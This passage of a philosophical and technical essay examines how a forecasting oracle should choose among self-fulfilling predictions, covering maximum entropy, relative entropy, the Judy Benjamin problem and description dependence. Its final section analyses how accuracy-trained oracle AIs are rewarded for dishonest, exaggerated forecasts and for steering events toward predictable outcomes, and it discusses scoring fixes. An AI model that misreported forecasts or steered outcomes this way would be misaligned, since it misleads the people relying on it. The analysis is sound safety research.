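Replacing the logarithm doesn't help. Under any proper scoring rule, the expected loss at a fixed point equals the entropy that Grünwald and Dawid associate with that rule, and for squared error that entropy is also highest at 0.8. If the oracle did not have to be correct, it would get its best log score by announcing about 0.975, which is even further from 0.8. The founder's chance would then be about 0.944 and the loss about 0.232.

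Caution about log loss therefore can't be used to defend 0.8. This doesn't make low entropy good for the founder, who gains nothing from the oracle's score.

Caution might still matter if the oracle doesn't know whether anyone will listen. Suppose investors either react according to f or ignore the announcement, in which case the founder's chance stays at 0.4. If they ignore it, the expected loss is H(0.4) + D(0.4||p), which is 0.984 for an announcement of 0.1, 1.055 for 0.8 and 1.424 for 0.9. These are the worst cases, since all three losses are smaller when investors react, so a cautious oracle limited to fixed points would announce 0.1. The repaired argument therefore supports choosing the fixed point closest to the baseline, measured by relative entropy in reversed order, rather than the one with maximum entropy.

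### Rare samples and announced outcomes

Sanov's theorem covers sets of isolated distributions as well as convex sets. But it describes unusual samples from the prior, and success rates after an announcement are not such samples.

If a hundred founders each had the baseline 0.4 chance of success, the probability that exactly 80 would succeed is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the oracle had told them all 0.8, and so made that their chance, the probability would be about 10 percent. Anyone who knew about the oracle and saw 80 successes would conclude that it had changed the founders' chances, and would not ask which kind of luck had produced the result.

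More generally, suppose the oracle gives all the founders the same number, and announces 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 with probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃. In a large group, the probability that about 80 percent succeed is then close to w₂, whatever the prior. Sanov's factor, exp(−nD(p||q)), doesn't apply here because it measures how unlikely the group is to depart from the prior by chance, and the shared announcement causes this departure.

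The same objection applies to counting sequences. If the oracle announces 0.9, each sequence with 90 successes is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable as each one with 80. There are only about 31 million times as many sequences with 80 successes, so 90 successes are about 112 times as likely as 80.

Counting equally likely sequences also ignores the connection that a shared announcement creates between outcomes. Suppose an observer thinks the oracle is equally likely to announce each of the three numbers. Each founder then has a 60 percent chance of success. If the observer learns that one founder succeeded, the chance for a second rises to 81 percent, because the first success is evidence that the oracle announced a high number.

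The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony made a similar point about dice in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973). Art Hobson had defended Jaynes for data that "do not link" one throw to another. Shimony replied that using a single die already links the throws, since a centre of mass away from the middle biases all of them. Such a link can exist even when the data contain no information about it, and in the founders' case it is known to exist.

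Rare samples matter when an oracle revises its forecast every year, because they can move the forecast away from the region near 0.9. How soon that happens depends on the size of the cohorts and on how strongly f pulls the forecast back. Neither the entropy of the fixed points nor their relative entropy to the baseline measures that pull.

### Is self-consistency evidence?

The remaining argument is Jaynes's original idea that a forecaster should be noncommittal about missing information. Someone who knows only a die's average lacks a lot of information about the die. But an oracle that knows f already knows the founder's chance after every possible announcement. It lacks only the number it will announce, and it chooses that number itself, so 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are its options rather than rival hypotheses about the world.

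A follower of Jaynes could reply that self-consistency counts as information under Caticha's definition, which is whatever affects rational beliefs. An oracle that knows it will publish its belief, and knows how people will react, can't rationally hold a belief that publication would make false, so self-consistency constrains what it can believe. The reply is fair, but this constraint excludes only beliefs that would turn out false, and the oracle has no evidence that favors any one of the remaining three.

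An older dispute shows why it matters whether a constraint is evidence. Kenneth Friedman and Shimony argued in 1971 that Jaynes's principle conflicts with ordinary probability theory. For a die with three faces, numbered 1, 2 and 3, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one third if nothing else is known. The table shows how someone would revise these probabilities after learning the die's long-run average.

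| Average | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2.2 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.438 |
| 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |

The probability of a 2 falls unless the average is exactly 2, in which case it stays at one third. But a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might have after learning more, weighted by how likely each is. Since none of those later probabilities is above one third, they can average one third only if the person is already certain that the die averages 2. Someone who starts at one third because they know nothing about the die would therefore have to be certain of its average. Shimony extended the result to any quantity with at least three different values.

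Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, give a stronger form of the objection that doesn't require assigning probabilities to the possible averages. They call a method of revising probabilities deceptive if some event's probability can fall but never rise, whatever the person learns. In a betting version with a three-sided die, someone who follows the method pays 33 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the die lands on 2. After learning that the average is 1.5 or 2.5, they sell it for 27 cents, though they could have foreseen that the price would not go up. For an ordinary die, the combined probability of the four middle faces can fall but never rise. In Jaynes's example, where the average is 4.5, it falls from 0.667 to 0.598.

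Defending Jaynes, Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, argued that expecting the middle value and having no reason to prefer any value "say the same thing", because both lead to the same distribution. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that a person who has learned the average knows something, while a person with no reason to prefer any value may know nothing. Friedman also distinguished expecting an average of 2 from being certain of it. Learning only a range for the average doesn't remove the problem, because maximum entropy then selects either equal probabilities or a distribution whose average is the end of the range nearest to 2.

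Caticha has a better reply. Every quantity has some average, so learning that a die has one adds no information. If a person has reason to think that this particular average matters, they already know more than that the die has three faces, and equal probabilities may no longer describe what they know. On this view, Friedman and Shimony were comparing two different states of knowledge.

Gaifman and Vasudevan reject the method as a general way to revise beliefs, but they offer a similar defence of Jaynes's own practice, based on his requirement that the constraints include every physical influence on the experiment. For the die, Jaynes had in mind the hollowed-out spots, which make the side with six spots lighter than the side with one and so shift the centre of gravity. This gives a physical reason to treat the average number of spots as the relevant quantity.

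The requirement works for the die but is awkward for the founder. The reaction function represents a physical influence, namely how investors respond, but the equation f(p) = p is a standard someone has set for the oracle. Nothing in the world enforces it. A complete list of the influences on the founder's chance would include the announcement itself. With the announcement included, her chance is fixed, and there is nothing left to choose by maximizing entropy.

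Jon Williamson, who defends maximum entropy, accepts that it can conflict with conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule of revising beliefs by conditioning on what one learns. In *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism* (2011), he argues that this conflict counts against conditionalisation. If he is right, maximum entropy can be a way to learn even where the two methods differ, but the oracle would still need to have learned something that bears on its choice.

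### Supposing instead of learning

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1987), in *Updating, supposing, and maxent*, distinguishes updating beliefs on evidence from supposing that something is so and asking what the chances would then be. He finds maximum entropy unsatisfactory as a rule for updating but reasonable for supposing. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021) likewise notes that Jaynes meant maximum entropy for assigning probabilities from constraints, not for revising an arbitrary prior, though later writers extended it to do that too.

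Supposing fits self-fulfilling predictions better than learning does, because it moves from one chance to another, and an announcement also moves the founder's chance away from 0.4. Supposing that the published forecast is correct, while changing the chance as little as possible, gives 0.1. This kind of supposing is probably the most natural philosophical reading of minimum cross-entropy selection with the baseline as prior. It supports maximum entropy selection less well, because that method starts from even odds although the founder's chance was never 0.5.

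The gaps are still a problem here, because Skyrms recommends the rule for convex closed sets. Another problem is that publishing 0.1 cuts the founder's chance by three quarters, whereas supposing that a die averages 4.5 doesn't affect the die. So even if the rule is a sensible way to imagine a small change, it may not be a good reason to cause one.

### From data to constraints

A forecaster who accepts self-consistency as information must still find out which predictions satisfy it. In practice, this means turning data into a constraint. Uffink's *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996) examines the usual rule for doing this, which is to set an expected value equal to the sample average. It finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and shows that the choice of rule affects whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditionalisation.

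Caticha agrees that sample averages are not expected values, although the two are close in very large samples. With small samples, Caticha would treat the expected value as unknown and estimate it by ordinary Bayesian methods, provided there is independent reason to think the quantity matters.

For the founder's oracle, the difference is large. If it has given 100 startups a prediction of 0.8 and 80 have succeeded, the estimate of f(0.8) has a standard error of four percentage points. But the fixed points at 0.8 and 0.9 would both disappear if f were only half a point lower. To reduce the standard error to half a point, the oracle would need results from about 6,400 startups given that prediction. With fewer, it would be applying an exact rule to a list of fixed points that may have one entry or three. The same uncertainty affects every rule that selects from such a list, including choice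 by consequences.

### The forecaster as an outsider

Most of Jaynes's reasoning applies again if we read the problem as one facing an outsider who knows f and knows that the oracle will announce 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, but not which. This outsider really is missing information. The investors never hear the outsider's forecast, and the oracle's choice doesn't depend on it. The outsider is in much the same position as an observer who predicts what players in a game will do without knowing their preferences.

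On this reading, the outsider's uncertainty can cover any mixture of the three announcements, which fills the gaps, so the minimax theorem holds. The cautious forecast is then 0.5. If the outsider instead gives the announcements equal probabilities, the forecast is their average, 0.6. Both forecasts are reasonable before the oracle speaks, but neither is a fixed point. If investors heard the forecast of 0.5 and treated it like the oracle's, it would be wrong.

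The outsider could also apply maximum entropy to the announcement and the outcome together. Before learning f, the outsider gives each announcement a probability of one third. After learning f, the outsider gives 0.8 a probability of 37 percent and each of the others 31 percent, which makes the forecast about 0.61. These are the same probabilities that an oracle randomizing by maximum entropy would use. Learning only how investors would react to each announcement has made the outsider more confident that the oracle will announce 0.8.

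That is an instance of a result about conditional probabilities, which Teddy Seidenfeld proved and Gaifman and Vasudevan prove in a new way. It goes back to an example of Bas van Fraassen's, in which a soldier learns how likely something is if she is in a certain region and becomes less confident that she is there. If the outsider learns only that an announcement of 0.9 would lead to a 90 percent chance of success, the probability that the oracle will announce 0.9 falls from 33 to 26 percent. Learning any other chance except one half would also have lowered it. This is hard to justify, since learning that an announcement would come true is, if anything, a reason to expect it from an oracle that tries to be correct.

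The outsider reading would yield 0.8 if the outsider had to guess one of the fixed points and cared only about the worst case. But that method doesn't always select the fixed point with the highest entropy, as the example of 0.4, 0.65 and 0.95 shows. An outsider would also normally know something about how the oracle works. If the oracle starts from the baseline of 0.4 and corrects its figure until the corrections stop, the outsider should expect it to announce 0.1.

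## Whether the choice depends on how outcomes are described and on the prior

So far the founder's company could only succeed or fail, but a lender might also want to distinguish companies that go bankrupt from companies that close with their debts paid. Suppose these two kinds of failure are equally likely, whatever the oracle announces. At the lowest fixed point, success then has a probability of 0.1 and each kind of failure has a probability of 0.45. The entropies at the fixed points 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.949, 0.639 and 0.394, so maximum entropy selection now gives 0.1 instead of 0.8, even though nothing about the company or its investors has changed.

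With k equally likely kinds of failure, each has probability (1 − p)/k, and the entropy is

−p log p − k × ((1 − p)/k) log((1 − p)/k) = H(p) + (1 − p) log k.

Splitting failure into k equally likely kinds adds (1 − p) log k to the entropy, where p is the probability of success. This term is largest where failure is most likely, so the split favors low predictions. Splitting success into m equally likely kinds adds p log m, which favors high predictions.

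| Description | Entropy at 0.1 | Entropy at 0.8 | Entropy at 0.9 | Selected | Equivalent prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, failure | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Two kinds of failure | 0.949 | 0.639 | 0.394 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Two kinds of success | 0.394 | 1.055 | 0.949 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Six kinds of success | 0.504 | 1.934 | 1.938 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

The last column gives the chance of success if every listed kind of outcome is equally likely, which is m/(m + k). The entropy of the full list equals

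log(m + k) − D(p||m/(m + k)),

so maximum entropy selection always chooses the fixed point closest to that figure. Someone who decides how finely to describe success and failure is therefore choosing a prior, perhaps without noticing.

Distinguishing even a rare kind of failure can change the choice. If only 7 percent of failures were bankruptcies, the entropy would be 0.553 for a prediction of 0.1 and 0.551 for 0.8, so the rule would still select 0.1.

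### Is there a right description?

The probabilities that maximum entropy selects can depend on how outcomes are described, a problem older than the principle itself. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) gives an example. Mr. X can distinguish three outcomes and knows nothing else, so maximum entropy gives the first a probability of one third. Mrs. Y can't tell the second and third apart, so she gives the first a probability of one half. *Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 2013) has a similar example about life on Mars. If someone knows only that the probability of life is at most 0.9, maximum entropy gives 0.5. If they describe life as "plant life or animal life", there are four combinations of plant and animal life being present or absent. Three of them include life, so the answer becomes 0.75.

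In these examples the probability can take any value in a range, so a modest change in the description changes the selected probability only modestly. The change is more abrupt when the fixed points are isolated. Grünwald also considers an event whose probability is either 0.1 or 0.95. Maximum entropy selects 0.1, which he calls a dangerous guess, and he prefers the minimax answer of 0.5. If we split the event into two equally likely kinds, the maximum entropy choice changes from 0.1 to 0.95, while the minimax answer changes only from 0.5 to 0.67.

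One reply is that many problems have a natural description. Grünwald gives the example of a die, whose six faces we have no reason to treat differently before we know how it is loaded. He thinks dependence on the description is a problem only when no description is natural. He also interprets maximum entropy as a strategy for a betting game. The description then corresponds to the list of tickets on sale, and people who bet on different things may reasonably bet differently.

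The founder asked about success and failure, so it is natural to describe the outcomes to her in those terms. The lender asks which of the three outcomes will occur, and that description is equally natural. An oracle that followed each question's wording would answer 0.8 to the founder and 0.1 to the lender. If the investors read only one of the answers, the company's prospects would depend on who had asked.

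Jaynes looked for the natural description in the symmetries of a problem. The difficulty is most obvious for continuous quantities, because the ordinary formula for entropy gives different results when someone changes the coordinates. In *Prior Probabilities*, he measured entropy relative to a function m instead:

−∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

This stays the same in all coordinates as long as m changes along with p. To find m, Jaynes asked which changes would leave a person facing an equivalent problem. For example, someone who knows nothing about the scale of a length is in the same position whether they measure it in metres or feet. Only an m proportional to 1/x stays the same under every such change of units, and it gives the range from 1 to 10 metres the same weight as the range from 10 to 100.

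The symmetry argument works well for a question such as which of four equally matched firms will win a contract. It doesn't help the founder, because success and failure are not interchangeable in her problem. Swapping them would turn her fixed points of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. So the argument gives her no reason to start from even odds or any other particular probability.

Jaeger instead changes the selection method. He first finds the coarsest description that can express everything known, then applies maximum entropy to it and leaves finer details unspecified. In the Mars example, this gives 0.5 under both descriptions. If the founder's oracle has information only about the fixed points for success, the coarsest description has two outcomes, success and failure, so the method selects 0.8 however many kinds of failure anyone lists. Grünwald proposes a similar repair that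 treats only the outcomes the constraint distinguishes as equally likely.

Both repairs are sensitive to information that seems irrelevant. Suppose the oracle learns that half of all failures are bankruptcies. To express this, it must distinguish the two kinds of failure, so it now has three outcomes, and the selection moves to 0.1. Yet the new fact is only about what happens to companies that fail, not how many will fail.

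Jaeger acknowledges that his method often returns a range instead of a single answer, and that a tiny change in what is known can alter the result abruptly. The first drawback is hard to avoid. The logician Jeff Paris proved that no method can always select a single distribution from a closed convex set and also give the same answer when someone replaces a statement with a more detailed equivalent, as in the Mars example.

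Paris and Alena Vencovská later argued that methods shouldn't have to meet this requirement, because the choice of description is relevant information. Jon Williamson similarly accepts that rational probabilities are relative to a language, which can reflect what its speakers have learned about the world. Someone whose language has separate words for plant and animal life may know more about life than someone whose language has one word for both.

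This is a reasonable defence of maximum entropy for individual believers, who can each use their own language. It is less helpful for an oracle whose announcement changes a company's prospects. If the right answer is 0.1 in the lender's vocabulary and 0.8 in the founder's, the designers still have to decide whose vocabulary to use.

### Refining the prior along with the outcomes

Relative entropy offers a better reply, because a prior can be split in the same way as the outcomes. Suppose the founder's baseline of 0.4 leaves a 0.6 chance of failure, divided equally among k kinds. The relative entropy is then

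p log(p/0.4) + k × ((1 − p)/k) log[((1 − p)/k)/(0.6/k)].

The k's cancel, leaving D(p||0.4), so the figures for the three fixed points don't change and minimum cross-entropy selection still gives 0.1. More generally, Grünwald states that with a fixed underlying measure, every description that can express the constraint leads to the same conclusions. This result extends a known theorem.

The cancellation requires the proportions within each group to stay as they were in the prior. If the announcement also changes how companies fail, the relative entropy has a second part. Let r be the share of failures that are bankruptcies after the announcement, and suppose the share was one half before. The total is

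D(p||q) + (1 − p) D(r||1/2).

The second part counts more at low predictions, because more companies fail at those predictions. Suppose publishing any forecast makes creditors less patient, so that 80 percent of failures become bankruptcies. With the baseline of 0.4 as the prior, the totals are 0.400 at 0.1, 0.373 at 0.8 and 0.570 at 0.9. The rule now selects 0.8, but it would still select 0.1 if we didn't distinguish the kinds of failure.

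### Judy Benjamin

The same second term produces the best-known counterexample to updating by relative entropy. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, adapted it from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, gets lost during war games. She thinks she is equally likely to be in Blue or Red territory and, within each, equally likely to be in the Headquarters Company area or the Second Company area. An officer tells her over the radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters Company area.

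Most people think this shouldn't affect her chance of being in Blue territory. But let b be that chance after the message, and r the announced probability. The relative entropy to her prior is

D(b||1/2) + (1 − b) D(r||1/2).

She can reduce the second part by becoming more confident that she is in Blue territory, where the message doesn't apply. The total is lowest when

log(b/(1 − b)) = D(r||1/2).

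For r = 3/4, the right-hand side is 0.131 and b is about 0.53. The two Red areas get probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.12. If the officer had said 7/8, b would have been about 0.58, and as r approaches 1, b approaches 2/3.

The result also conflicts with ordinary conditioning. Suppose Judy knows that the officer will say either 3/4 or 1/4. Both messages would raise her confidence to 0.53, so she ought to have that confidence before she hears either. Friedman and Shimony found the same difficulty with dice. According to Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities*, Teddy Seidenfeld strengthened Friedman and Shimony's result in 1986 by showing that no richer set of possibilities would let conditioning reproduce the relative entropy answer in Judy's case. Grünwald and Halpern study a simpler class of cases and find that the two methods agree only in essentially trivial ones.

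Peter Williams pointed out that the intuitive answer also has a difficulty. If r = 1, the message seems to mean that Judy isn't in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so b should be 2/3. If b has to change smoothly with r, it can't stay at one half for every other message. Van Fraassen thought this might be the start of the justification that relative entropy needed.

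Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, defend the intuitive answer by treating the message as a fact about the officer's beliefs. Judy considers all the ways he might divide his probability among the four areas and treats them as equally likely. His probability that she is in Blue territory is then independent of r. When she conditions on his message and adopts the average of his possible beliefs, her probability stays at one half, whatever value of r he reports. Grove and Halpern avoid Williams's objection by reading r = 1 as a report that the officer's probability is extremely close to 1, so Judy doesn't learn for certain that she isn't in the Second Company area.

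Grove and Halpern's solution also depends on how the officer's probabilities are described, because a uniform distribution over those probabilities is not uniform over their squares. Grove and Halpern admit that no choice is uniquely correct. Judy must also assume that the officer would have sent a message of this form in any case. They conclude that she has to think about where the information came from and cannot replace that thinking with a mechanical rule.

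Other authors change the measure or defend the surprising answer. Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend the intuitive answer with a different distance function, which amounts to reversing the order of relative entropy. The total then becomes

D(1/2||b) + ½ D(1/2||r).

Since the second part no longer depends on b, b stays at one half. By contrast, *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports the standard method. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon, 2019) examines Anubav Vasudevan's suggestion that the standard method makes sense if Judy charitably assumes that the officer left out nothing relevant. Williamson's argument against conditionalisation is partly a reply to van Fraassen.

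The counterexample is stronger against relative entropy as a way to learn than as a measure of influence. Judy is trying to learn where she is, and the message doesn't change her location. But when creditors react to a forecast by bankrupting more companies, they change what happens, and they change it for more companies if more fail. Someone who wants the oracle to influence the world as little as possible has a good reason to count that effect, even if counting it moves the selection to 0.8. With the reversed order, the effect adds the same 0.134 at every fixed point, so it doesn't influence the selection. Using relative entropy to measure influence still requires someone to decide which effects to count.

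### Whoever sets the prior

Refining the prior along with the outcomes stops the choice from depending on how outcomes are described, but it lets the prior determine the choice. Someone who wants a particular fixed point can always get it by using that number as the prior, and a smaller change is usually enough. With the investments assumed earlier, moving the founder's prior from 0.43 to 0.45 takes it past a switch point and raises her funding from 1 million dollars to 18 million.

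Honest error can have the same effect. Suppose the oracle estimates the baseline from 100 comparable startups that received no forecast, and their true chance of success is 0.4. The estimate would be 0.44 or more about 24 percent of the time, and the oracle would then announce 0.8 or, very rarely, 0.9 instead of 0.1. Reducing the risk to 1 percent would take about 900 startups. Somebody would also have to decide which startups are comparable, so the announcement would depend on how companies are described. If 38 percent of startups in the founder's industry succeeded and 46 percent of those in her city did, either rate would seem a reasonable prior, but the two lead to different announcements.

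The choice still jumps when several priors are averaged. Ranking the fixed points by their average relative entropy to the priors gives the same order as using a single prior whose log odds are the average of theirs. If two advisers put the baseline at 0.3 and 0.6, the combined prior is about 0.445, which leads to 0.8. If the second adviser lowered the estimate to 0.58, the combined prior would be about 0.435, which leads to 0.1.

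Any rule that announces one of several separate fixed points must either ignore the prior or jump from one fixed point to another as the prior moves gradually from 0 to 1. Learning from the baseline also jumps, at 0.8. It is therefore better to judge a rule by whether it jumps in a sensible place.

Heitzig thinks the choice should jump at the unstable fixed point, where the direction of revision changes. Under relative entropy, it jumps elsewhere. Investors would push forecasts of 0.43 and 0.45 both towards 0.1, but the rule's choice switches somewhere between 0.43 and 0.45. Heitzig has other objections to reporting an interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point, which he says "sounds better but is wrong". These objections apply to relative entropy to different degrees.

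An interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point may not be self-consistent. With a baseline of 0.6, the nearest stable fixed point is 0.9, so the oracle would report 0.6 to 0.9. If investors adopted 0.6, the actual chance would be 0.54, which is outside the interval. Minimum cross-entropy selection avoids this problem because the oracle announces a single fixed point, which matches the actual chance if investors take it at face value.

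Heitzig also objects that readers who started at the baseline and kept revising would never reach the reported endpoint. This objection does apply to relative entropy. When the baseline is 0.6, minimizing relative entropy selects a different endpoint from the one readers would reach by revising. But the objection matters little for an oracle that knows the reaction function and makes only one prediction.

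Heitzig says that choosing the nearest point pursues an outside objective and so brings back the discretion he wants to remove. For minimum cross-entropy selection this is only partly right, because designers can fix the rule and the prior in advance. The discretion returns if the oracle estimates the prior itself, since a small bias in that estimate can determine which outcome it selects. Designers could instead take the prior from a public record named before anyone asks a question. Auditors can check a published prior more easily than a preference hidden in a list of outcomes, so minimum cross-entropy selection has a practical advantage over maximum entropy selection, even though both depend on somebody's choice.

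## Whether an entropy rule makes an oracle AI safer

A published rule is useful only if the oracle follows it. An oracle AI, which answers questions and takes no other action, appeals to safety researchers because it doesn't have to pursue goals in the world. But the obvious way to train one is to reward it for accuracy, and if its answers influence events, that reward can favor some events over others.

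### What a reward for accuracy favors

Suppose developers reward the founder's oracle with a strictly proper score, and for now it considers only the three fixed points. Let G(q) = S(q, q) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true chance is q. For any announcement p,

S(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0),

which is a straight line in q. Because the score is strictly proper, this line lies below G everywhere except at q = p, where the two touch. A curve that lies above all its tangents is convex, so G bends upwards, and when G is smooth

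S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

At a fixed point, q equals p, so the last term disappears and the oracle's expected score is G(p). Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that a fixed point between others never has the best score. The founder's 0.8 is one eighth of 0.1 plus seven eighths of 0.9, so G(0.8) is lower than the same mixture of G(0.1) and G(0.9). At least one of 0.1 and 0.9 must therefore score better than 0.8.

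For the logarithmic score, G is minus the entropy, so the founder's 0.8 scores worse than 0.1 and 0.9, which tie. In the bank-run example, 0.6 also scores worse than 0.1 and 0.9. The oracle scores better when the outcome is easier to predict, whether or not there is a run.

Changing the score can change which extreme forecast the oracle prefers. If developers added a small bonus to the score whenever a startup succeeds, the founder's oracle would prefer 0.9 to 0.1. A bonus for failure would have the opposite effect. The score stays strictly proper in both cases, because a forecast that doesn't influence the outcome can't change the expected bonus. No strictly proper score would make 0.8 the best of the three, so developers can't produce maximum entropy selection here just by choosing a different one.

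### Why the best-scoring report can be dishonest

The oracle may do better still by announcing something that isn't a fixed point. In the election example from the beginning, the chance of winning is f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p and the only correct forecast is 0.6. If the oracle's loss is its squared error, the expected loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the election is. If the oracle announces 0.6, the prediction is accurate and the loss is 0.240. If it announces 0.8, the true chance becomes 0.68. The inaccuracy adds 0.014, but the second term falls to 0.218, so the total is 0.232. The expression simplifies to 0.2p² − 0.32p + 0.36, which is lowest at 0.8. This is the performatively optimal prediction, and it misleads voters by overstating the true chance by 12 percentage points.

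A small exaggeration pays because its cost starts out tiny. Moving the announcement from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.00004 to the loss through inaccuracy and removes about 0.0008 through predictability. In general, if the best report p is strictly between 0 and 1, and f and G are smooth, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) G′(p)/G″(p).

For squared error the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − ½), which is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in the election. An honest report can satisfy the equation only if f or G is flat at that report. G is flat at ½ for scores that treat both outcomes alike. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, under mild conditions on the draw, the probability that a report is both optimal and honest is zero.

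They also show that if the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the best report on a yes-or-no question misses the true chance by at most L/2 under squared error and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. For the election, these limits are 0.20 and 0.09. The logarithmic score reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it, since the best report is about 0.73 and produces a chance of about 0.65.

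The founder's oracle would exaggerate too. Under the logarithmic score, its best announcement is the 0.975 found earlier. Under squared error, it would do equally well by announcing certain success or certain failure, since either would come true 95 percent of the time.

Rewarding accuracy can make forecasts too cautious as well as too extreme. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares two models. In one, the true chance drifts towards the forecast, and the best-scoring forecasts are too extreme. In the other, a confident forecast makes the result closer, perhaps because a candidate's supporters stay at home, and the best-scoring forecasts are too cautious. A designer who doesn't know how people will react therefore can't correct the forecasts by always making them more cautious or always making them more extreme.

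Chan also considered fining forecasters whom an audit catches misreporting. In the election example, an expected fine equal to the squared distance between the report and 0.6 would lower the best report from 0.8 to about 0.63. If forecasters received constant pay instead of a score, only the fine would matter, and honesty would be best. But the auditor has to know the right answer, and Chan doubts that anyone knows how to fine an algorithm.

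For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that designers can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit L on the slope of f. Their score has stakes that grow exponentially with the forecast. If G′(p) = exp(Kp), the error is at most L/K, so keeping it within one percentage point when L is 0.4 requires K = 40. A small misreport is then penalized nearly 800 times as heavily at two thirds as at one half, and an oracle trained on such a score might be imprecise about probabilities near one half. Any score that achieves similar accuracy has a comparable imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given limit on its slope.

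To estimate the size of the problem, they simulated 1,000 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes and found the best squared-error report for 948 of them. The Euclidean distance between the report and the resulting distribution averaged 0.100 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The error tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from equal probabilities. The simulations used artificial worlds in which forecasts have considerable influence, so they don't show how inaccurate a real oracle would be.

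### When the incentive would matter

Training on historical data doesn't reward a system for influencing outcomes, and a stop-gradient can remove that reward from training on live data. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways the incentive could still arise. A system might search for the answer with the best expected score. It might learn to predict from past data and then generalise badly to questions whose outcomes its answers affect. Developers or customers might also select whichever of several systems performs best.

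Suppose two firms each advise a hundred founders in the same position, and one announces 0.8 to all its clients and the other announces 0.9. Both sets of forecasts are correct, but the first firm's expected log loss is 0.500 and the second's is 0.325, and the second would have the better record about 98 times in 100. Customers who chose forecasters by their records would favor the firm that made its clients' prospects more predictable, even if neither firm had meant to influence anything.

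For the founder, this happens to be good news. With other questions it could be disastrous, because success and catastrophe can be equally predictable. Hudson's extreme example is that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one".

### What an entropy rule would change

Maximum entropy selection would remove both problems if the oracle followed it. The oracle could make only correct predictions, which rules out exaggeration, and it would never choose among them by favoring the more predictable outcome. It would also get no reward for finding new ways to make people easier to forecast. This is the best safety argument for the rule, and it doesn't depend on Jaynes's reasoning about missing information.

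It is hard to get a trained system to follow the rule. One might add an entropy bonus to the logarithmic score, so that the oracle receives an extra H(p) for announcing p. At a fixed point the bonus exactly cancels the expected log loss, so the founder's three predictions would tie. But the problem is that the original score rewards predictable outcomes, whereas the bonus rewards uncertain reports, so the oracle would have a reason to misreport even events that no forecast could affect. If such an event had a 90 percent chance, the oracle would score best by announcing about 71 percent.

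A better correction subtracts the unpredictability of the outcome itself. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, score a forecast by an estimate of how far it is from the distribution it produces. For squared error the target is (p − f(p))², without the second term that made exaggeration worthwhile. If n outcomes follow the same announcement p and a share v of them are successes, an unbiased estimate is

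(p − v)² − v(1 − v)/(n − 1).

When two founders are both told 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 if both succeed, −0.16 if only one does, and 0.64 if neither does. If each founder's true chance of success is 0.8, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, so the average penalty is 0. It would also be 0 for a pair told 0.1 or 0.9 if that were their true chance. In the election, announcing 0.8 would have an expected penalty of 0.014, so 0.6 would be best. The table compares the reports that score best under each reward.

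| Reward | Best report in the election | Resulting chance | Best report for the founder | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 or 1 | 0.05 or 0.95 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.975 | 0.944 |
| Estimated distance from the result | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | Same as the report |

The method needs at least two outcomes for each announcement, so it can't be used for a single election or a founder whose case is unique. It gives all the fixed points the same reward. Developers could then add an entropy rule to choose among them without working against the reward, which they can't do with an ordinary proper score.

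### Steering towards uncertainty

An oracle that always chose the self-fulfilling prediction with the most uncertain outcome would still steer events. Suppose a government asks how likely a border dispute is to become a war, and the fixed points are 0.02, which would reassure both armies, and 0.4, which would lead them to mobilise. An oracle using maximum entropy would announce 0.4, making war twenty times as likely as if it had announced 0.02. An oracle rewarded by the logarithmic score would announce 0.02 if it considered only fixed points, so the supposedly dangerous incentive leads to the better result here.

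The rule limits the steering in one respect, because it gives the oracle no reason to seek influence beyond choosing from the list of fixed points. An accuracy reward, by contrast, can favor any announcement that makes events easier to predict. But an oracle that answered thousands of questions under the entropy rule would repeatedly push events towards even odds. Wars, epidemics and bank runs normally have low probabilities, so this would usually make them more common.

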